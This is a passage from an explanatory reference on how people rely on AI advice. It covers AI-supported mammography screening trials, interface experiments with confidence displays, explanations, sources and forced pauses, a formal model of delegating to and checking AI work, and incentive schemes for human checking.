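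A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) reported this number in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
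| **Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared)** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met this standard. It does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the difference between 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless presents the difference as fewer missed cases.

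The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier, and some might never have caused symptoms. Results from later screening rounds should help distinguish these possibilities.

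The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Removing the second reader for most examinations explains the saved work, but the extra cancers detected may be due more to the marks and the visible scores. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. A method that treats human accuracy as fixed doesn't account for this kind of change in behaviour.

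Most of the radiologists were experienced, and they all worked at one centre with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026) offers some support from a different programme. It modelled a similar procedure and estimated that the procedure would reduce the work by 44% and miss one cancer that routine double reading had found.

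A programme could save more of its radiologists' time by letting the AI clear the lowest-risk examinations without a radiologist. In the Swedish safety check, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this took about 600 hours, or about 100 hours per cancer. A programme with too few radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere. But Lång and colleagues favour keeping a radiologist in charge of every recall decision, partly because the legal and ethical position of an AI that reads alone is unsettled.

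*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial in which 31,301 women had their examinations assessed in two ways. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, the AI cleared the low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI procedure cut the radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but it also increased recalls by 14.8%, more than the trial's standard allowed. The extra recalls must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help, because women whose examinations the AI cleared were not recalled.

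## Changing how advice is presented to improve reliance

When a case goes to a person, the organisation still has to decide what she sees and when. It can ask for her own answer before showing the AI's, display the AI's confidence, explain the advice, make her wait before she decides, or vary these measures from person to person. Each has helped in some experiments and failed in others.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

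Someone who answers before seeing the advice can compare it with her own view, so she may notice when the advice is wrong. Designers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for measures that interrupt automatic acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these measures to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make staff stop and think.

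Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others, depending on the design, had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

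| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the right answers they had lost to bad advice. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on meals where the advice was right. Going by the figures, their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would gain about one right answer per 100 cases and lose about five.

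The three designs gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead an office to choose the wrong design.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's assessment first, and at least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. The order affected the AI more visibly: in a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when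 it had received them and 3% when it had not.

Answering first also takes time on every case, including the many where the person and the AI agree. It makes the most sense when the AI is often wrong and the person knows enough to notice.

### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence display is meant to help people see which advice needs a closer look. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the display is misleading. Their 184 participants attempted 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled high, medium or low confidence. The simulated AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot had solved about 26% unaided.

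The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was misleading on seven, where the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. The next table converts the odds that Fregosi and colleagues report into approximate shares.

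| Label | Right first answers lost after wrong advice | Wrong first answers left uncorrected after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | 30% | 35% |
| **Low confidence** | 10% | 85% |

People tended to follow advice marked "high" confidence and ignore advice marked "low", whether or not the label matched the advice's accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed mismatches, partly because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when confidence matched accuracy. But people also rated high-confidence advice as more useful in general, so the difference may only reflect how many "high" labels each group of puzzles contained.

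The 20-point gain is probably more than a real display could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues classify individual cases as calibrated or miscalibrated, but even a perfectly calibrated tool is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks as 90% likely to be correct. The gain they report is what labels might add if they never misled people about an individual answer.

Staff are unlikely to notice when an AI's displayed confidence is misleading, so the organisation has to check the display before they see it. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people who used an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Overreliance was 41% with this AI and 28% with a well-calibrated one.

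People must also judge how likely their own answers are to be right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested a way of bringing participants' confidence in their answers closer to their accuracy. When participants disagreed with the AI, they then more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, theirs or the AI's. This improved some measures of appropriate reliance but not others.

### Putting uncertainty into words

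Chatbots usually express confidence in words, and the wording can mislead. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises earlier research that found models answering in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. A reader who took "certainly" as a good sign would have put more trust in the less accurate answers. Newer models may behave differently, so an office should test the model it uses.

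In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared wording with other displays of confidence in an experiment with 5,151 American adults in June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions signalled high or low confidence. Some used a label or a percentage, and others used words, such as a remark that plant experts agreed or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions.

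Signals of high confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. This effect did not differ detectably between wording, labels and percentages. Percentages received the lowest trust ratings, though the differences were small. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer detectably affected their trust.

Warren and colleagues measured impressions, so their experiment can't show whether anyone would have made a better decision. Their interviews with eight users suggest one reason confidence displays have little effect. Some users read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work. A line such as "85 of the last 100 answers with this label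 were right" would rule out most of these readings, although the researchers didn't test it.

Warnings can also make people too cautious. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation should let people check whether the AI's reasoning is sound. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%.

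Bansal and colleagues found that explanations added no significant benefit on any of three tasks. Explanations tended to make people agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so people were more accurate when its advice was right and, on two of the tasks, less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried presenting arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the uncertain advice, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and explanations written by a person did no better.

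Other early experiments had mixed results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered a reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Reading an explanation takes effort, and if checking it is as much work as doing the task, people may accept the answer without checking. An explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

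In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, people who saw the path accepted as many wrong answers as those who saw only the exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate than those who saw only the exit. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. A written list of turns, for example, takes more effort to check than a highlighted path.

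The maze results apply best where errors are easy to see. If a claims tool highlights the policy clause it applied, a clerk can check it in seconds, but if the tool writes a fluent paragraph about why the claim "appears consistent" with the policy, she would have to read the whole file to find out whether that is true.

### Citing sources

Language models give long explanations by default, and many now link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, and for each question saw a response from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The times in the table are averages across right and wrong responses.

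| What the response included | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.97 |
| **Explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.07 |
| **Sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.32 |
| **Explanation and sources** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.37 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as they had in the older experiments. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but people took about 20 seconds longer per question. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw no supporting material followed wrong answers more often than right ones.

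Which display makes people most accurate also depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 63% with answers alone, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Explanations would then beat sources only because they make people follow the chatbot more.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked on a source still got only 37% of questions right, compared with 24% for those who saw links but did not click. Those who clicked also took about twice as long. People chose whether to click, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference.

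Some people caught mistakes without leaving the page. One response included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

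Links can also reassure people without informing them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chatbots and concluded that current designs often reduce them to static decoration. Putting the evidence beside each claim may not be enough to fix this. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a display of this kind lowered trust in the language model among 26 users but did not detectably change how much they relied on it. A study that small could have missed a real change, and several participants had little time to edit the model's output.

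### Forcing a pause

A pause gives people time to think without adding anything to read. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested two kinds of pause on people answering school science questions. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

When participants' trust was above 8, the software showed them the advice and made them wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Other participants, when their trust was below 5, saw the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared, which had little effect. A delay may work better when people can examine the advice while they wait. But the two pauses were also used at different levels of trust, and the 30-second wait in the meal experiment reduced overreliance even though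 it came before the advice.

Pausing for ten seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds up to nearly three hours of staff time, and pausing for 30 seconds adds up to more than eight. An office could reduce this time by pausing only on cases where a mistake would be serious.

Withholding part of the answer is another way to make people think, but it can remove information they need. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied on wrong answers less when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the whole solution.

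### Adapting to how much the person trusts the AI

The same display may help someone who trusts the AI too little and harm someone who trusts it too much. In Srinivasan and Thomason's diagnosis task, doctors with high trust in the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

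Srinivasan and Thomason therefore adapted the explanation to the user's level of trust. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested each change separately with 30 lay people or 20 doctors per condition, mostly with a simulated AI. The table covers only cases where the user had first disagreed with the AI, and its ranges span the different tasks and AI systems.

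| | Reasons for the answer, when trust was low | Reasons against it, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall in the targeted error** | 13–31% (underreliance) | 10–23% (overreliance) |
| **Fall in total inappropriate reliance** | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| **Rise in accuracy of final decisions** | 10–19% | 8–20% |

Total inappropriate reliance is the share of right advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice that they accepted, so someone who tossed a coin would score 100%. In a further test with a real but small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, this total fell from 83.5% to 68.2% at moments of low or high trust, and accuracy at those moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. People became better at telling good advice from bad, but they still made many mistakes. The gain over a whole session was smaller because the software left the display unchanged when trust was moderate.

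Giving reasons for the answer every time worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy, which supports adapting the display. But when the software showed supporting reasons, it also made people wait 15 seconds before they could decide, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

The method would be hard to use in an office, because participants reported their trust after every case, when they had just learned the right answer. A claims clerk may wait months to find out whether she was right. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier cases, but their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and every method was poor at identifying moments of high or low trust.

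High trust can also be justified. The calibrated AI was right 71% of the time and lay people 67%, so a doubtful user had many AI mistakes to catch. If the AI were right 95% of the time, arguing against its answers whenever someone trusted it could do more harm than good. An office that adapts explanations to users' trust should compare that trust with the AI's record, and tell staff that the system adapts its explanations.

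### A test for any change

A change in presentation improves reliance if people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Showing sources alone passed this test in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, while showing explanations alone failed because people accepted more wrong answers. The forcing designs in the meal experiment also appear to have failed, because people rejected more wrong advice but did worse when the advice was right. A change that fails this test may still be worth making if accepting wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

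An office can test the new screen by randomly assigning cases to it or the old one, then counting how often clerks reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Suppose clerks now accept 60% of the AI's wrong advice, and the office hopes to cut this to 45%. The office needs about 170 pieces of wrong advice on each screen for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the AI is right nine times in ten, that means about 1,700 cases per screen.

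Those cases would include about 1,530 correct recommendations on each screen, enough to detect a fall in acceptance from 90% to about 87%. A smaller trial could miss such a fall, even though the office would reject 46 more correct recommendations on the new screen while avoiding only 26 wrong ones.

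## Deciding whether to hand over a task and how much to check

A well-designed screen helps little if a worker approves the AI's output without reading it. A worker who can hand over a whole task must decide whether to do so and how much effort to spend checking the result. In the experiments described earlier, people missed many mistakes because of overconfidence or misplaced trust, but a worker may also skip a check because the expected benefit doesn't justify the effort.

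*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this decision. The workers in the model know exactly how accurate the AI is and always choose what is best for themselves, yet some produce worse work with the AI than without it.

### How the model works

The worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: *d*, the probability that she delegates a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort she puts into checking its output. The chance that the task succeeds is:

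Success = (1 − *d*) × *p_w* + *d* × *p_a* + *d* × (1 − *p_a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *p_w*

Each term is one way of getting the task right.

- **(1 − *d*) × *p_w*:** she does the task herself and succeeds, which happens with probability *p_w* whenever she tries.
- ***d* × *p_a*:** she delegates, and the AI succeeds, with probability *p_a*.
- ***d* × (1 − *p_a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *p_w*:** she delegates and the AI fails, but she notices the error, with probability *φ*(*s*), and redoes the task successfully.

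If she does no checking, *φ*(*s*) is zero. It rises with effort, but more and more slowly, because the obvious mistakes turn up first. Her skill at checking is *α*, and with a higher *α* she catches more errors for the same effort.

The work also has a cost, mostly in her time and attention:

Cost = (1 − *d*) × *C_w* + *d* × (*C_a* + *C_v*(*s*) + (1 − *p_a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *C_w*)

Doing the task herself costs *C_w*. If she delegates, she bears the costs of using the AI (*C_a*), checking (*C_v*) and redoing the task whenever she catches an error.

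The worker and the institution that employs her value the outcome differently:

Worker's utility = *b_W* × success − *ℓ_W* × (1 − success) − cost

Institution's utility = *b_I* × success − *ℓ_I* × (1 − success) − *ξ* × cost

Here *b* is the benefit of a success and *ℓ* the loss from a failure. The institution usually has more at stake than the worker. It also bears only a fraction *ξ* of the cost of her effort, for example through higher pay for a heavier workload.

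### Why the best choice jumps between three modes

For any given level of checking, each equal increase in delegation changes the worker's utility by the same amount. If delegating one task in ten makes her better off, delegating all ten makes her even better off. Her best *d* is therefore 0 or 1, so she either does the task by hand, delegates it unchecked, or delegates it with checks.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the choice with a worker who succeeds 75% of the time and an AI that succeeds 65% of the time and costs nothing to use. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and a failure costs the worker 6 and the institution 12. The institution bears 30% of the cost of her effort. Checking costs *s*, and the share of AI errors she catches is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2*αs*).

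With these numbers, unchecked delegation lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, so she loses 1.4 on average and prefers unchecked delegation if doing the task herself would take more than 1.4 units of effort. Success is worth 26 more than failure to the institution, so it loses 2.6 on average and gains only 0.3 for each unit of effort she saves. It prefers unchecked delegation only if the task would take her more than about 8.7 units. Between 1.4 and 8.7, the worker gains from unchecked delegation and the institution loses.

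Suppose doing the task costs her 2. The table shows what she does at different levels of checking skill, with working by hand in the first row for comparison.

| Checking skill (*α*) | Best choice | Checking effort (*s*) | AI errors caught | Success | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any, without AI** | By hand | – | – | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| **0.1** | Delegate unchecked | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
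| **0.25** | Delegate and check | 0.44 | 18% | 70% | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| **0.5** | Delegate and check | 0.72 | 42% | 76% | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| **1** | Delegate and check | 0.72 | 59% | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The worker gains from the AI in every row, but the institution gains only if her checking skill is above about 0.38. At a skill of 0.25, she checks the AI's work, but the institution still gets less than it did when she worked by hand. The best checker in the table spends no more effort than the worker in the row above, but catches more errors.

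Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so the numbers don't show how common such losses are. The sharp switch also depends on every task being alike. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with the amount of delegation, some workers delegated only part of their tasks. When they mixed easy and hard tasks, the boundaries between workers who gained and those who lost became smoother, but some workers still did worse with the AI.

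### How a better AI or a better checker can lower quality

A faster worker who is poor at checking might lose 1 unit of utility by doing the task herself. Doing it by hand leaves her with 3.5, and delegating without checking would give her 3.1, so she does the work herself and the institution gets 7.2. Then a new version of the AI raises its accuracy from 65% to 70%. Delegating without checking now gives her 3.8, so she switches, and the institution's utility falls to 6.2.

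She switches to the AI once its accuracy passes about 68%, but the institution doesn't recover its loss until the AI reaches about 74%, just below her own 75%. An upgrade is therefore most dangerous when it leads people to rely on the AI before it is good enough to replace them.

A small gain in checking skill can do similar harm. Suppose the task takes a worker 1.25 units of effort and her *α* is 0.24. Checking is slightly too laborious to make delegation worthwhile, so she works by hand and the institution's utility is 7.1. If a short course raises her *α* to 0.26, delegating with checks becomes slightly better for her. She then catches about 23% of the AI's errors, and the institution's utility drops to 6.3. It doesn't return to 7.1 until her *α* reaches about 0.38.

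### Remedies in the model

**Training in checking.** More skill at checking never hurts the institution if the worker already delegates, but for people who still work by hand, a little training may be worse than none. Huang and colleagues find that improving a worker's checking is usually a cheaper way to reach a set standard than making her own work more efficient. But they assume, without supporting data, that a unit of either skill costs the same to teach. For the poor checker in the table, better tools would also solve the problem if they cut the cost of her own work from 2 to just under 1.4, because she would go back to doing it herself.

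The institution can reward the worker for each success by giving her some of its benefit. If it transfers 1 unit to the poor checker in the table, she still delegates unchecked, and the institution's utility falls from 4.9 to about 4.3 because it pays her for successes the AI would have achieved anyway. It would have to transfer 6 units to make her work by hand again, which would leave it with 2.4. A 1-unit reward is enough for a worker close to the switching point. If her own work costs 1.45, she would return to doing it by hand, and the institution would get 6.3 instead of 4.9.

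Huang and colleagues also let the institution choose a different reward for each worker, with better results. But in that version they also assume a benefit from higher motivation that grows with the square of the reward, so part of the improvement comes from that assumption.

**Rewards for checking.** If the institution can see how much a worker checks, it can reward checking directly. Huang and colleagues tried a reward of 0.2 for each unit of effort. For the worker with an *α* of 0.25, this raises the institution's utility from 6.0 to 6.3 after paying the reward. For the worker with an *α* of 0.1, the reward is too small to make any checking worthwhile.

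Because only people who delegate can earn this reward, it may also lead people who would do the work well by hand to delegate instead. The worker whose own work costs 1.25 and whose *α* is 0.24 would start delegating, and the institution's utility would fall from 7.1 to 6.4. The remedy also requires a way to observe effort. An office can count the source documents a clerk opens, but the clerk can open them without reading them.

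**Correcting beliefs about the AI.** Overrating the AI makes the problem worse. If the AI is right 65% of the time but the faster worker believes it is right 70% of the time, she delegates just as she would with the better version, and the institution gets only 4.9. Underrating the AI can protect the institution. For example, the poor checker in the table would go back to working by hand if she thought the AI was right 60% of the time. But good checkers who underrate the AI too much may miss its benefits.

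*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who decides how many projects to take on and how much effort to give each. A more capable AI always raises total output if she judges its ability accurately, and can lower output only if she overrates the AI. In the model by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, accurate beliefs are not enough, because the worker bears only a small part of the loss from a failure. If an office has told its staff exactly how often the AI is wrong and they still approve bad work, it should look at what they gain or lose by checking.

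### How far the assumptions hold

The model applies to tasks on which the AI is less accurate than the worker. If the AI is more accurate, even unchecked delegation raises the success rate, so the harm in the examples can't occur. As AI systems improve, fewer tasks should be at risk.

Huang and colleagues assume that a worker who catches an AI error succeeds on her second attempt as often as she does on any other task. If that rate is 75%, perfect checking would bring her to 91%. But the cases the AI gets wrong may also be harder for her. If she gets only half of them right, perfect checking brings her to 82.5%, and training her to check has less benefit.

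They also assume that she never rejects a right answer. The model therefore leaves out a mistake made by the radiologists and kidney specialists described earlier, who lost much of the AI's benefit by giving too little weight to good advice. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician from the radiology experiment, using 38 cases. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone managed 36.8%. To obtain these figures, they removed the cases in which the clinician appeared to override a correct AI output, because the model doesn't allow for them. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to set the model's parameters, and it is not evidence that the model is correct.

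People's ability to check AI answers probably also varies by task. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, 68.2% of participants said they could verify the AI's answer to difficult problems, and 59.1% said so for complex ones. These figures are self-reported, and participants' actual ability may be lower.

People also check some outputs more than others, whereas the model assumes equal effort on every output. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of interviewees explained that they checked more when a mistake would have worse consequences, which fits the model's account of stakes. A display can also help people choose what to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one kind of uncertainty signal reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones.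 People without a signal did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. Focusing checks on answers that are more likely to be wrong catches more errors for the same effort, much as a higher *α* would.

Finally, workers may misjudge how much time AI saves them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools made software developers 19% slower although they believed they were 20% faster. The paper attributes the slowdown to instructing the AI and checking its work, which took longer than the AI saved. A worker in the model would have noticed this and gone back to working by hand. The 19% figure may not apply to current tools, and a follow-up in 2026 became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI.

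### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the best-known experiment on whether a better AI makes people try less, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from a survey of adults who had taken a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

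The table adds the effects that Dell'Acqua estimated to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| | Followed the AI | Time per application | Right decisions | Accuracy score, including confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| **AI right 75% of the time** | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| **AI right 85% of the time** | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% | 7.16 |
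| **AI right over 99% of the time** | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The evidence that they made better decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in right decisions could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52), and the difference in the accuracy score was borderline (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 look back at the experiment, nevertheless describes the results as "clear and striking".

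The phrase "falling asleep" also fits the data poorly. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. The weaker AI made people work harder than usual, perhaps because they had to consider both the application and a recommendation they doubted.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more serious objection that recruiters who used the 85% AI relied on it too little. The AI alone would have beaten them by more than 10 points, so they would have done better to follow it every time. A less accurate AI is a poor remedy for too little reliance. Collins also notes that the recruiters were told the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected their effort as much as the accuracy figures did.

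Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. If recruiters agreed with the AI that was 75% accurate on 53% of applications and were right on 75.4%, they must have rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations. That rate is surprisingly high for people who were right 72% of the time unaided, so the estimates for this group are less trustworthy.

The experiment therefore supports the idea that people adjust their effort to the AI's quality. It can't show whether unchecked delegation lowers quality in the way Huang and colleagues describe, because the AI that was right 85% of the time was more accurate than the recruiters.

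### Paying people to think for themselves

The expected-value account at the start of this reference left out effort. It held that a person should rely on the AI whenever *m*, its chance of being right, is larger than *h*, her own. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, add a cost *λ* for working out the answer herself. With a reward *R* for a right answer and a loss *L* from a wrong one, she then does best to accept the AI's answer whenever:

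*m* ≥ *h* − *λ* ÷ (*R* + *L*)

With a reward of 10, a loss of 40 and an effort cost of 5, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 80% of the time would accept the answer of an AI that is right only 70% of the time. She knows her own answer would probably be better, but the improvement isn't worth the effort.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether bonuses could offset this drawback. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, people could accept the AI's answer or choose from 16 labels themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The other groups earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen it themselves. The bonus was either 3 pence on any photograph or 6 pence only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

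| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer directly** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| **Chose to answer, then gave the AI's answer** | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| **Accuracy** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| **Photographs completed** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance. But when every photograph carried a bonus, people often took the longer route and then entered the answer the AI had already given. Some said they did this for the money.

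The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one point overall, and by about seven points on photographs that people tend to judge better than the AI. Holstein and colleagues report that both gains were statistically significant, but with 60 people per group, an ordinary test could not distinguish gains of that size from chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs gives about 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 without a bonus. Where speed matters, the office would have paid the bonus and got slightly fewer correct answers.

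### Why rare errors are expensive to catch

Paying workers for accuracy becomes less effective at encouraging checks as the AI improves. Suppose a thorough check costs a worker £1 of effort and always catches an error. For checking to be worthwhile, she must earn at least £10 more for a right answer than for a wrong one if the AI errs once in 10 cases, and at least £1,000 more if it errs once in 1,000. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that under any scheme that bases pay only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. They propose mixing in tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus for catching those errors.

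This result extends work by Bastani and Cachon. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that an organisation may respond by delaying the better AI, accepting its occasional failures or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already shown in theory that an organisation might choose the last option, investing less in an AI's reliability to keep its staff making an effort.

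Accepting the failures is often sensible. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an uncaught error costs £500, a £1 check prevents an average loss of only 50 pence, so it isn't worth doing. If an error costs £100,000, the same check prevents an average loss of £100. In that case the organisation has good reason to want every case checked, but a worker on an ordinary accuracy bonus has almost no incentive to do it.

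These are theoretical results about people who respond only to pay. Many claims handlers and doctors check their work because they care about the people affected or would be ashamed of a mistake. In the model by Huang and colleagues, such motives would give the worker more to gain from success and more to lose from failure, which would bring the worker's stakes closer to the institution's.

### Predictions that still need a test

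Huang and colleagues' central prediction is that people who judge an AI correctly will produce worse work when it improves, because they will stop doing the task themselves. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Their claims that people switch modes abruptly and that a little training in checking can backfire also lack direct evidence. There is no direct evidence on rewarding people for checking either, since Holstein and colleagues paid people for answering independently, not for checking.

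An experiment to test the model would first measure how well each participant does the task and how many AI errors they catch for a given effort. Participants would then work with an AI whose accuracy rises in announced steps from far below their own to slightly above it. Each time, they would choose between doing the task themselves, accepting the AI's work and checking it. If the model is right, participants who work fast and catch few errors for their effort should start accepting the AI's work unchecked while it is still less accurate than they are. They should make this switch later when a right answer pays more.

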